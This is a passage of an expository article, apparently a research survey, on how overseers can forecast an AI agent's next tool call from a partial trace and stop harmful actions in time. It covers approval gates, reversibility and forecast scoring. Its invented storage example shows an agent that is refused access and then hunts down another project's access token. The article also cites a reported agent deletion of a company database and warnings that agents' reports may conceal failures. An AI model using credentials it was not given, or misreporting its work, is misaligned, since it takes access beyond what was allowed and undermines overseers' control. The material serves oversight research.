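# Predicting an AI agent's next action from a partial trace, in time for a person to intervene

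## AI agents, action traces and the overseer's task

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing actions, such as tool calls, clicks or commands, and reading their results. Most agents today pair a large language model, which writes text, with software that carries out the actions specified in that text. They edit code, operate browsers, query databases and send messages, sometimes for hours without human involvement. A chatbot's error usually stays on the screen as text, but, as Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an agent's error can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer.

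Many agents run under an overseer, a person or program that watches the agent and may intervene by blocking, replacing, pausing or redirecting its actions. Because actions arrive one at a time, the overseer works from an unfinished record. A warning can prevent harm only if it comes before the harmful action takes effect.

Predicting an agent's next action is one way to give an overseer more time to intervene. It is easy to confuse with four related tasks: forecasting how the whole run will end, choosing when to step in, halting an action in time, and improving the result. An overseer can be good at one of these tasks but poor at the others.

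### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its version in the developer documentation for its agent software. The model receives the task, a description of the available tools and the history so far. It responds with text, one or more tool calls (structured requests to run a named function on given inputs), or both. The software runs the requested tools and returns the results to the model, which then responds again. The run ends when the model responds without a tool call.

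One round of this loop is a step. In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees that three fail. It opens the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls in sequence.

A step can hold more than one action, as the edit and the second test run show. Some designs forbid this, such as the robot-control software in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which allows exactly one tool call per step because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. When a step can hold several calls, an overseer who guesses "the next action" may be guessing only one of them.

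Chen and colleagues formalize the loop by treating the agent as a policy, a rule that selects an action a_t at step t based on the agent's internal state, its latest observation o_t, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The observation is partial, since relevant facts may be hidden, delayed or already out of date. This limits how far ahead anyone can predict. To predict the next action, an overseer has to anticipate only the model's choice, because the last result is already available. To predict two steps ahead, the overseer must also guess what the environment will return in between.

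### The four stages of an action

An action is first proposed, when the model has written the request and nothing else has happened. It is then pending until the software dispatches it by sending the request to the tool or service. The action then runs, and it completes when the tool finishes and returns a result or an error.

Published standards divide a tool call into slightly different stages. The Agent Client Protocol, which governs messages between agents and the programs that display their work, uses "pending" for calls whose input is still arriving or that await approval. It has other statuses for running, completed and failed calls, but no separate one for dispatch. The working draft of AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to applications, separates proposal from execution more clearly. The agent proposes the call, and if the application provides the tool, the application executes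 it.

Stopping an action works differently before and after dispatch. Before dispatch, the software can withhold the request. In Anthropic's system, a developer can install a hook, a small function that runs before the tool does and can reject the call. A rejection blocks only that action, and the run continues. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

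Once an agent's action has been dispatched, a request to stop it may fail. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets the sender request cancellation of a call in progress. But the cancellation request can arrive after the work has finished, and the receiving server may ignore it if that kind of call cannot be cancelled. The protocol's library for the Ruby programming language, documented in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, does not forcibly terminate a running tool. The tool's code has to check for the cancellation signal and exit.

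### What a trace contains and what it leaves out

A trace is the record of an agent's steps. The trace prefix, h_t, is the part that exists after t steps, and it is the only evidence an overseer has while the agent works. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the prefix's contents into four kinds of event: actions, the agent's written reasoning, observations from the environment, and messages the user adds along the way.

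For each action, a trace may give the tool's name, the exact input, the raw output and the files affected. Much of this is optional under the Agent Client Protocol. The protocol requires a readable title describing each call, but the agent's side writes it. The protocol's security guidance is therefore that display programs should show commands and file paths in full, and that calls should not be approved automatically based on the title alone.

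Written reasoning is also an uncertain source. In Anthropic's system, a setting controls whether the developer receives the reasoning text. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that written reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent's actions, and that agents' reports can conceal failures.

Other gaps come from how the software manages the agent's working history. When a long run approaches the limit of what the model can take in, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary. When an agent hands part of the job to a subagent, a second agent working under it, only the subagent's final response comes back. The main agent's working history therefore lacks the early details and the subagent's individual steps, and an overseer can see them only if the developer has saved them elsewhere.

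A fuller trace creates a different problem because someone has to read it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test in which researchers asked five cooperating agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words.

### An example: freeing up storage

In an invented example, a small company rents storage volumes (virtual disks) from a cloud provider, and an employee asks an agent to free up space. The overseer sees the following trace, one row at a time.

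| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the storage volumes in the account | Eight volumes, with names and sizes |
| 2 | Read a configuration file | The names of the volumes that the test system uses |
| 3 | Ask the provider when the largest volume was last in use | Credential error: access refused |
| 4 | Search the company's files for another credential | One match, in another project's folder |
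| 5 | Open the matching file | An access token, with no note of what it permits |

The agent has changed nothing so far, because four of its actions only read data and the provider refused the fifth. Each action also has an innocent explanation, since credentials expire and the employee did ask for space, which probably means deleting something. But the agent now holds a token that nobody gave it for this task. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. That distinction matters here because the same delete command could reach one test volume or the whole account, depending on the token. The case resembles a real loss at the software company PocketOS. Alger reports in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (2026) that, by the founder's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

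### Three forms of oversight

An overseer can approve actions before they happen, watch the agent as it runs and interrupt if necessary, or review the run afterwards. Passi and Singh distinguish auditing, real-time monitoring and steering (setting the agent's limits before it starts), and place approval under both monitoring and steering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints separately from monitoring. Separating the two is more useful for studying prediction, because an approver and a watcher need to foresee different things.

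Approval relies on an approval gate, which holds a pending action until a reviewer accepts or rejects it. The reviewer can see the next action but must predict its consequences. At step 4 of the storage example, a gate would show a file search, and a reviewer who considered only the search might well approve it. Some approvals also cover future actions. With the Agent Client Protocol's "allow always" option, a user accepts later calls of the same kind without seeing them. A user who chooses it is in effect making a prediction about everything the agent will do within that scope.

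Watching depends much more on prediction. The agent does not wait, so an overseer who reacts only to what is visible may be reacting to an action that has already taken effect. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button helps only if the user can tell when to press it.

As users gain experience, they seem to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Newer users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was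 to supply missing technical context or corrections. Anthropic interprets the increases in autonomous running and interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent anything.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards requires no forecast, and it can catch errors that a live observer would miss. Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory where an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. The agent used one fly to represent the group, and by chance its numbers fell within tolerance. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's procedure. In the storage example, a reviewer would find the borrowed token just as easily, but the volume might be gone by then.

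### The overseer's questions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as an outer loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening around the inner loop in which the task gets done. With a fast agent, the overseer has to complete a pass through the outer loop before the agent does damage. After step 5 of the storage example, that pass involves answering five questions.

Next-action prediction means estimating, from the prefix h_5, which action the agent will propose at step 6. The agent might ask the employee for access, repeat the refused query with the new token, or delete a volume.

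Outcome prediction means estimating from the same prefix how the whole run will end, for instance in harm or failure. It does not require predicting the exact steps. An overseer may not know whether the agent will run a query or delete something next, but still suspect that the run will end badly because the agent has started using someone else's credentials. How strong that suspicion should be depends partly on the base rate, which is how often runs in general end badly.

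*Must I act now?* Every harm has a last preventable step, the latest step at which an intervention can still prevent it. If a gate holds all deletions, that step is the deletion itself, so the overseer can let step 6 pass and learn more. Without a gate, the overseer may have to act on the search for credentials, while the evidence is still ambiguous.

Whether an overseer can stop an action in time depends on the lead time and the stop latency. Lead time runs from a usable warning to the moment the action takes effect. Stop latency runs from the stop order to the moment the agent stops affecting the world. The lead time has to cover the stop latency plus the time the overseer spends reading and deciding.

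The overseer has to judge whether an intervention will help. Stopping the agent leaves the storage full, and refusing its request without explanation may lead it to look for a third credential. Telling it which volumes are safe to remove might let it finish the job.

### Reversibility and the price of a late intervention

The harm from a late answer depends on whether anyone can undo what the agent has done. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file. Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse but allow a remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions allow no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one; their example is deleting unique data that has no backup.

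They then ask what it costs to correct an agent partway through a run:

cost of correction = cost of compensation + cost of abandoned work

If the correction conflicts with an action that changed nothing, the agent has nothing to compensate for. If the action is reversible, the agent only has to perform its inverse, which usually takes little effort. If it is compensable, some loss remains however capable the agent is, and if it is irreversible, the agent can no longer reach the corrected goal. These claims follow directly from the definitions and are not empirical findings about agents.

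Better software can help reduce the second term, abandoned work. In 1,008 test runs, Zhai and colleagues' agent went back only to just before the earliest action that conflicted with the correction and could not be exactly undone. It did about as well as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. However, the tests used simulated tools already labelled with their reversibility class, and real tools seldom come with such labels.

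*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out the practical conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone saved that state in full, whoever does the repair already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The same command can therefore be reversible in one company and irreversible in another.

Delay can make an agent's edit harder to undo, even when a saved copy exists. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring the whole copy recovered the original contents but erased legitimate work that somebody had added after the agent's edit. A more careful merge kept both the original contents and the later work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved.

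Researchers have not settled on which actions count as irreversible. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists sending communications as irreversible, along with financial transactions and deleting or overwriting data. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi place deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Whether a sent message can be remedied depends largely on the harm, since a correction fixes a wrong meeting time but not a leaked password. *POLAR* (2026), a system that screens agents' tool calls, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which fits these cases better than a yes-or-no classification.

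The definitions also affect how common irreversible actions appear to be. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, using Claude to classify them. Waghmare and Sufi gave their most severe label to 115 of 536 available tools, or 21.5%. The two figures are compatible because agents call harmless tools far more often than dangerous ones. Waghmare and Sufi's labels are drafts, and when one of them reviewed 148 with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as more severe. By either measure, an overseer sees long stretches of harmless activity and an occasional irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes consulting a person only after such an action as notification rather than control.

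In the storage example, the trace up to step 5 does not show whether a deletion could be undone. The data would be recoverable if a snapshot of the volume were stored where the agent's token cannot reach it, but backups kept on the volume itself would be deleted with it. An overseer could require a confirmed snapshot before any deletion, much as Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation of a saved state before they treat an action as restorable. The overseer could apply this rule without predicting the agent's behaviour, although the snapshots would take up some of the space the agent was supposed to free.

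## What it means to predict the next action, and how well observers do it

A snapshot rule works without a forecast, but an overseer who wants a warning before the agent even proposes a deletion needs one.

A full forecast assigns a probability to every action the agent could propose next, given the trace prefix:

P(a_(t+1) = a | h_t), where the probabilities of all possible actions a add up to 1

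After step 5 of the storage example, an overseer might put the chance of another listing at 60%, a read at 25%, a deletion at 10% and a question to the employee at 5%. Two overseers with the same prefix can reasonably give different numbers, because one may have watched the agent for months while the other is new to it. Neither can expect to be certain, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prefix can lead to different actions on different runs.

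### From a trace to probabilities

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a predictor called ROTE that produces such a distribution from a short trace. A language model reads the observed actions and writes many small Python programs, each one a guess at the rule the agent is following. ROTE then weights each program λ by how well it accounts for the actions so far, where o_i is what the agent observed before action a_i:

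P(λ | h_t) ∝ P(λ) × P(a_1 | o_1, λ) × P(a_2 | o_2, λ) × ... × P(a_t | o_t, λ)

Each program outputs exactly one action for each situation. Real behaviour is noisier, so ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. Its forecast is the weighted average of these probabilities over the most likely programs.

Suppose ROTE had two candidate programs for the storage agent and initially gave them equal weight. Under the "persistent" program, an agent that is refused access looks for another way in, while under the "polite" program it asks the employee. With five possible actions and ε set to 0.1, the credential search at step 4 has a probability of 0.9 under the persistent program and 0.025 under the polite one, so that step favours the persistent program by 36 to 1. But if neither program deletes anything, the predicted probability of a deletion is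 0.025 regardless of their weights. A predictor of this kind can give a useful warning only about behaviour that at least one of its candidate programs includes.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated household. ROTE correctly predicted which of 19 tools the agent would use next 53.7% of the time. Asking a language model directly achieved 33.3% at best. The test scored one prediction per run, near the end of the run, and checked only the tool's name, so "pick up" could count as correct without identifying the object.

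### How much detail the forecast includes

An overseer who can predict that an agent will delete something, but not what it will delete, knows too little to judge the action. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly accuracy falls as predictions have to include more detail. Two language-model agents, one playing a robot and the other a human, shared household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen, but could not send each other messages. Each agent predicted its partner's next action before choosing its own.

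The researchers compared the robot's predictions with its human partner's actions at several levels. If the robot predicts that its partner will place a cup on the table, and the partner places it on the table next to a plate, the prediction has the right action type and main target but not all the right arguments. If the robot predicts that its partner will walk to a book, and the partner picks the book up, the prediction has the right object but the wrong action type. The robot had to choose among 14 types of human action, in homes that averaged about 12 rooms, 56 pieces of furniture and 5 objects.

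The table gives the robot's accuracy when the agents could see each other's activity and pool their knowledge of objects whenever they were in the same room. Each model played both agents in 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Type of action | Type and main target | Type and all arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.4% | 26.3% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.5% | 21.3% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 30.3% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
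| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 11.9% | 9.9% |

Each figure in the right-hand column is the model's accuracy on the action type multiplied by how often it gets every argument right once the type is right. For Llama 3.1 70B, that is 35.4% × 65.5% = 23.2%. Seeing the partner and sharing object knowledge mostly improved predictions of the action type. Even with both, the models often predicted the type of action correctly but not what the partner would act on.

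These figures count only the partner's next action. Because the partner was usually mid-action at the time of the prediction, Szlatincsán and colleagues also calculated a lenient score that accepted either the ongoing action or the next one. On that score, Llama 3.1 70B reached 55.5% for the action type and 34.1% for the type with all arguments. Across all the conditions with partial information, switching from lenient to strict scoring lowered accuracy on the type by an average of 36.5%, so many of the answers that the lenient score accepted had identified the ongoing action rather than predicted the next one. This distinction matters to an overseer because identifying a running command that the trace already shows is not a prediction.

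Even the right-hand column requires less detail than an overseer would want, because the scoring ignored which particular object was involved, so "spoon 3" counted as "spoon". Under the same rule, deleting an empty test volume and deleting the customer database would both count as "delete a volume".

In one respect the test was harder than an overseer's job, because each agent lost sight of its partner whenever they were in different rooms. The researchers therefore gave the two Llama models complete, constantly updated knowledge of the home. The best strict accuracy on the type of action rose to only 45.9%. None of the four models is close to the strongest available in late 2026, so newer models may predict more accurately.

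Accuracy also depends on how many options there are. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), language models predicted the next action of people working in pairs. One person, the Guide, could only send messages, while the other, the Follower, could also draw. Every model predicted the Guide's type of action perfectly because there was only one type. Predicting what a message would say was much harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.17 for how closely its predicted messages matched the Follower's real ones in meaning, and 0.38 when it also received annotations of the participants' mental models.

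Easy predictions can also raise an average. In the household test, once a partner had finished its work, the only correct prediction was "done". Such moments made up 30.5% of the predictions by DeepSeek's robot in the condition shown in the table. The average would not show whether an observer did well at the end of a run but badly in the middle, where most of the consequential choices come.

Skill at a task was a poor guide to skill at prediction. DeepSeek V3.2 completed the most tasks, but without shared information its robot was the worst predictor of the four, at 27.9% on the lenient score. Instructing the agents to predict lowered the share of tasks they completed in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The same happened in all four combinations with complete knowledge of the home.

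Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect premature commitment, in which an agent leaves a job undone because it expects its partner to do it. That would fit the data, but the instruction also made the prompts longer and added descriptions of the partner's tools, which could account for some of the loss. An overseer could make a similar mistake by relaxing because they are sure the agent will ask before it deletes anything.

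### Scoring a forecast

All of these studies measure top-1 accuracy, which is how often the single best guess is right. The storage forecast shows what this measure leaves out.

| Next action | Forecast | Log loss if this action happens |
|---|---|---|
| List | 60% | 0.51 |
| Read | 25% | 1.39 |
| Delete | 10% | 2.30 |
| Ask | 5% | 3.00 |

If the percentages are accurate, then in 100 situations like this one the agent lists 60 times, reads 25 times, deletes 10 times and asks 5 times. An observer allowed one guess per situation does best by always guessing "list", which is right 60% of the time but never warns of a deletion.

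Log loss scores the whole distribution. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the action the agent took. Lower is better, and a confident mistake raises the score much more than a hesitant one. The forecast in the table has an average log loss of 1.03 over the 100 situations.

A complacent forecaster might give "list" 60% and "ask" 5%, as before, but "delete" only 0.1% and "read" 34.9%. The best guess is still "list", so top-1 accuracy remains 60%. But each of the ten deletions now has a log loss of 6.91, which raises the average to 1.41. That is slightly worse than the 1.39 scored by someone who knew nothing about the agent and gave all four actions 25%, and top-1 accuracy does not reflect it.

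Log loss has a weakness too, because it treats all actions alike. Listing and reading account for about 63% of the loss in the table, so a forecaster could improve the average by learning to tell those two harmless actions apart, without getting any better at predicting deletions. An overseer who cares about deletions should therefore check the deletion forecasts separately. If a deletion follows about one time in ten when the forecaster gives it a 10% chance, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. An alarm that went off at every such forecast would still be false about nine times out of ten.

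Top-1 accuracy looks especially good when the action being predicted is rare. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its sample, a predictor that always answers "not irreversible" is right 99.2% of the time but never warns of an irreversible call.

Right-or-wrong scoring has a different problem when an agent has many options. Scores then bunch together near zero, which can hide real differences between observers, as Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. They asked 86 people to predict an agent's next move in a four-in-a-row game on a 36-square board, where a random guess over the whole board would be right less than 3% of the time. The strategy game StarCraft II has about 10^26 legal actions per step, by one estimate.

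To address this, they give partial credit based on the agent's own preferences. The agent in their game scores every square, so a person who picks its second choice can earn more than one who picks its last. Many game-playing agents calculate such scores, but a language-model agent that writes a free-form command does not come with a ranked list of alternatives. Actions that the agent rates almost equally can also have very different consequences. The agent may have only slightly preferred deleting volume 3 to deleting volume 4, even though only one of them holds the company's accounts.

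### Predicting several steps in a row

Errors add up quickly when an observer tries to look further ahead. If a prediction is right 80% of the time at each step, and success at one step is independent of success at the others, the chance of getting five in a row is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328, or about 33%

If errors at each step are independent, an observer with 80% accuracy per step has an 11% chance of predicting ten steps in a row correctly. To have an 80% chance of predicting five in a row, it would need to be right about 96% of the time at each step. Llama 3.1 70B predicted fully specified actions correctly 23.2% of the time, and at that rate it would get five in a row right about once in 1,500 attempts.

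The independence assumption often fails for agents. Suppose an observer works out the agent's routine in 80% of runs and predicts every step of those correctly, but gets every step wrong in the other 20%. Accuracy at each step is 80%, and so is the chance of getting five in a row. At the other extreme, if every run contains exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any of the five steps, accuracy at each step is still 80%, but the observer never gets a whole sequence right. A per-step accuracy of 80% is therefore compatible with any five-step accuracy from 0% to 80%, so researchers who want to draw conclusions about sequences have to measure sequence accuracy directly.

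There is also a reason to expect accuracy to fall as people predict further ahead. Agents react to the result of each step, and someone who forecasts five steps at once hasn't seen the results in between. If the provider refuses the storage agent's new token, the agent's next move will depend on that refusal.

An overseer seldom needs to predict the whole sequence of actions. It may be enough to know whether a deletion will happen at any point in the next five steps. The chance of at least one deletion grows with the number of steps. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a deletion, the probability over five steps is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Forecasting where a run will end is a separate task with its own methods.

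### How well people predict an agent's moves

Researchers began asking people to predict an agent's moves as a way to test explanations, reasoning that an explanation that helps people understand the agent better should also help them say what it will do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants saw three frames from a game of Pacman, either as screenshots or as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most influence the agent. They chose which way Pacman would go and explained why. In one case, 60% of those who saw saliency maps predicted that Pacman would keep going down towards the pellets.

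A year later, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) reported a larger experiment in which 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simplified strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects on the map. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group received no explanations. After each prediction, the other groups saw saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each option, or both.

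Accuracy varied widely between decisions. At four of the 14 decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly. At others, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. People had difficulty when the agent acted against their intuitions. At one point it attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that was threatening a friendly object, and 77% of participants predicted incorrectly. Nobody's predictions improved noticeably over the session.

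At three decision points, the people who saw both kinds of explanation were the least accurate at predicting the agent's next action, and the people who saw none were the most accurate. The group with both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. This group described how the agent made its decisions significantly better than the group without explanations did, but that understanding did not reliably help them predict what it would do next.

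That experiment allowed up to twelve minutes for the first decision and eight for each later one, far longer than the 45-second median turn of Anthropic's coding agent.

Explanations have helped more when people receive them before predicting. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw part of an agent's path, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high with explanations from the method under test as in the three comparison conditions (two simpler kinds of generated explanation, and no explanation). Multiplying the odds by 4 would turn a 50% chance into 80%, and by 18 into about 95%. The method's explanations describe the agent's pattern of behaviour, which an overseer with only a list of actions would have to discover alone.

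Jha and colleagues tested people on that harder task. In a small grid world with coloured blocks, 25 participants watched 20 steps by a human player and then predicted the next five, choosing each time from six actions. A parallel study used players controlled by short scripts, such as one that patrols the walls clockwise. Unlike ROTE, participants were also given three earlier examples of the same player's behaviour.

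Jha and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and ROTE on the scripted players, and they describe ROTE's accuracy on the human players as human-level. Over several steps, ROTE was right about 52% of the time with scripted players and 33% with human ones, compared with 17% for random guessing. ROTE's scores are only a rough guide to how people did, because a non-significant difference in a small study does not show that two groups are equal. The language models given only the record and the rules scored between 15% and 18% on the human players, about the level of chance.

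ROTE predicted repetitive movements, such as going up until blocked and then down, better than people did. But people did better when the player was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. This is mildly encouraging for human overseers, since the agents they watch are usually pursuing goals too.

Nobody appears to have published a study in which people see a language-model agent's actions one at a time and predict the next. The nearest evidence comes from games with four to 36 options, most of them played by agents with fixed habits. An agent that writes commands should be harder to predict because it has far more options, though it may also write down what it intends to do, which should help. Researchers could use stored traces to run an experiment. They would reveal each trace step by step, ask people who use such agents at work for probabilities before each new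 action, and score their predictions alongside those of software predictors.

### Predicting by imagining oneself in the agent's place

An observer can correctly predict an agent's next action without understanding the agent, by working out the sensible thing to do. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in a simpler setting in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict the outputs of programs that sort texts into categories, with and without explanations of how the programs worked.

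Even when the models received only a description of the task and the names of the categories, their predictions matched the programs' outputs more than 70% of the time on several sets of texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the programs were wrong on half of them, so a model that always gave the right category would have scored 50%. A score of 70% means that the model shared at least 40% of the programs' mistakes. Adding explanations changed the predictions little. Poché and colleagues conclude that the models were probably solving the sorting task themselves for the most part, although they do not claim that the models made no use of the explanations.

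Something similar may happen with agents, although acting over many steps is much more complex than sorting texts. In the household experiment, sharing object knowledge helped Gemini predict its partner even when it could not see what the partner was doing. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent in this position can base its prediction on what it would do itself, though they did not test this directly.

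This shortcut works as long as the agent does what the observer would do. An overseer who would never use a borrowed token without asking will tend to predict that the storage agent will ask. That prediction fails when the agent uses the token without asking, which is when oversight is needed. The participants who expected the game agent to defend its friends seem to have made a similar mistake.

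An observer who knows nothing about the particular agent could score very well on a sample of ordinary runs, so a test of overseers should include plenty of cases where the agent departs from the sensible course. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend that tests in their own field include more cases where the observed program is wrong.

### Predictable harm and harmless surprise

Suppose the storage agent has deleted the oldest volume every Friday for months without trouble. This Friday, the oldest volume contains the only copy of last year's accounts. An overseer who knows the routine puts the probability of a deletion at 95%. The agent then deletes the volume, which destroys the accounts but gives the forecast a log loss of only 0.05.

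On another day, the same agent interrupts its work to print a calendar for 1994. The overseer had given this a probability of at most 1%, so the log loss is at least 4.6. The command changes nothing, and the agent goes back to listing volumes.

An alarm that went off whenever the agent did something improbable would interrupt the calendar action and let the deletion through. Surprise does suggest that the overseer has misjudged the agent and should trust the next few forecasts less. But it measures how far the action departs from the overseer's expectations, whereas the harm depends on what the action does to the volume. To use a forecast, the overseer also has to judge how much harm each possible action would do. In the Friday case, the 95% forecast is useful because it comes before the agent has proposed anything, while there is still time to check what the oldest volume contains.

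## What an observer gains from seeing more than the actions

The overseer who could forecast the Friday deletion had learned the agent's routine by watching it for months. Someone who can also read the agent's reasoning, inspect its internal computations or run a second copy of it might be able to forecast its actions in a situation it has never faced.

The table compares six kinds of observer access after step 5 of the storage example, when the agent has just opened a file containing another project's access token. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it produces its output.

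| What the overseer has | What it could add | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and results only | A pattern, such as looking for another way in after a refusal | The pattern also fits an agent that will ask before using the token |
| Written reasoning | A remark that the token may allow deletions | The text may leave out what drives the next action |
| A stated plan | The next few steps in order | The agent may change the plan after the next result |
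| Activations | Signs of deletion that the text never mentions | A model can represent deletion without being about to delete anything |
| A copy of the agent | Samples of what the agent does from this point | The copy may receive different results from its tools |
| The agent's own forecast | A direct answer about the next step | The answer may not match what the agent does |

### Plans and simulations in a box-pushing game

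Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared plans, activations and simulated copies in one set of experiments. Their agents were neural networks, but not language models, and had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

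The main task was to predict the agent's next five moves from the current state of the game, S_t, and the current move, A_t:

P(A_(t+1), A_(t+2), ..., A_(t+5) | S_t, A_t)

A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. In a second task, the researchers painted a random empty tile blue and estimated the probability that the agent would stand on it within five steps. The blue tile had no effect on the game.

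Two of the four agents compared, MuZero and Thinker, plan with a world model, which is a neural network that predicts how each move will change the game.

| Agent | How it chooses a move | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches possible futures with a fixed procedure | The simulated sequence of moves that its search visited most |
| Thinker | Searches possible futures in a way it has learned | Every sequence it tried |
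| DRC | Has no world model but shows signs of planning | Activations from its memory layers |
| IMPALA | Shows no signs of planning | Activations from its last image-processing layer |

For the inner-state method, Chung and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 moves by each agent and trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast what came next. One version received only the game state and the current move, and another also received the agent's inner state.

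Seeing MuZero's plan raised accuracy in predicting its next five moves from 40% to 87%. If errors at each step were independent, that would be a rise from about 83% to 97% per move. Seeing Thinker's plans helped about as much. MuZero may still depart from its plan, because it searches again at every step.

The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved move predictions only moderately, and they did not help with the blue tile. Chung and colleagues think the networks may have ignored the tile because it never affected the agents' reward. An overseer could have the same problem if training never rewarded the storage agent for checking who owns a credential, because the agent's activations may then contain little about ownership.

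For the simulation method, the researchers trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, placed a copy of the agent in it, let the copy play five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The conditions were favourable, since the agents always chose their top-rated move and the world model was very close to the real game.

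Chung and colleagues then made accurate simulation harder by shrinking the world model, making the game ignore a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or displaying the agent's character up to one step from its true position. Move predictions based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. A rough model can be enough for planning, which mainly requires identifying promising moves, but a simulated copy of the agent has to react to every mistake in the model. For instance, the small model showed a box passing through a wall, and an agent that has never seen this may behave differently from usual.

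For the blue tile, neither method was consistently better under these conditions. The researchers used plans only with the planning agents and simulation only with the other two, so some of the difference in robustness could come from the agents themselves.

### Running a copy of a language-model agent

An overseer who has a language-model agent's full working history, and the same model and settings, can estimate the probabilities of the agent's next action without a world model. The overseer submits the history to the model many times and counts the proposed actions, without carrying any of them out.

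Rare actions are hard to detect by sampling. If the agent has a 10% chance of proposing a deletion, there is about a 4% chance that none of 30 samples will include one. If the agent's chance is only 1%, that figure rises to 74%.

Sampling one step ahead also gains the overseer little time. The copy takes about as long to respond as the agent does, and an approval gate would show the real proposal just as soon. A copy is more useful for looking several steps ahead, but then the tools have to be simulated. If the simulation accepts the borrowed token and the real provider would not, the copy will follow a different path from the real agent, much as the Sokoban agents did in a poor world model.

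### Testing whether activations help

Researchers usually cannot check an explanation of a model's behaviour directly, because they do not know the true cause. The simulatability test, on which the game experiments with saliency maps are based, instead measures how much the explanation improves an observer's predictions of what the model will do. In the counterfactual version, the observer predicts how the behaviour would change if someone edited the input.

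*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of such tests built from real prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Someone who had correctly attributed the error to the names could have predicted that change.

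The researchers turned these experiments into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. A second language model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five queries to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about the activations.
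- A natural-language autoencoder describes them in free text.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

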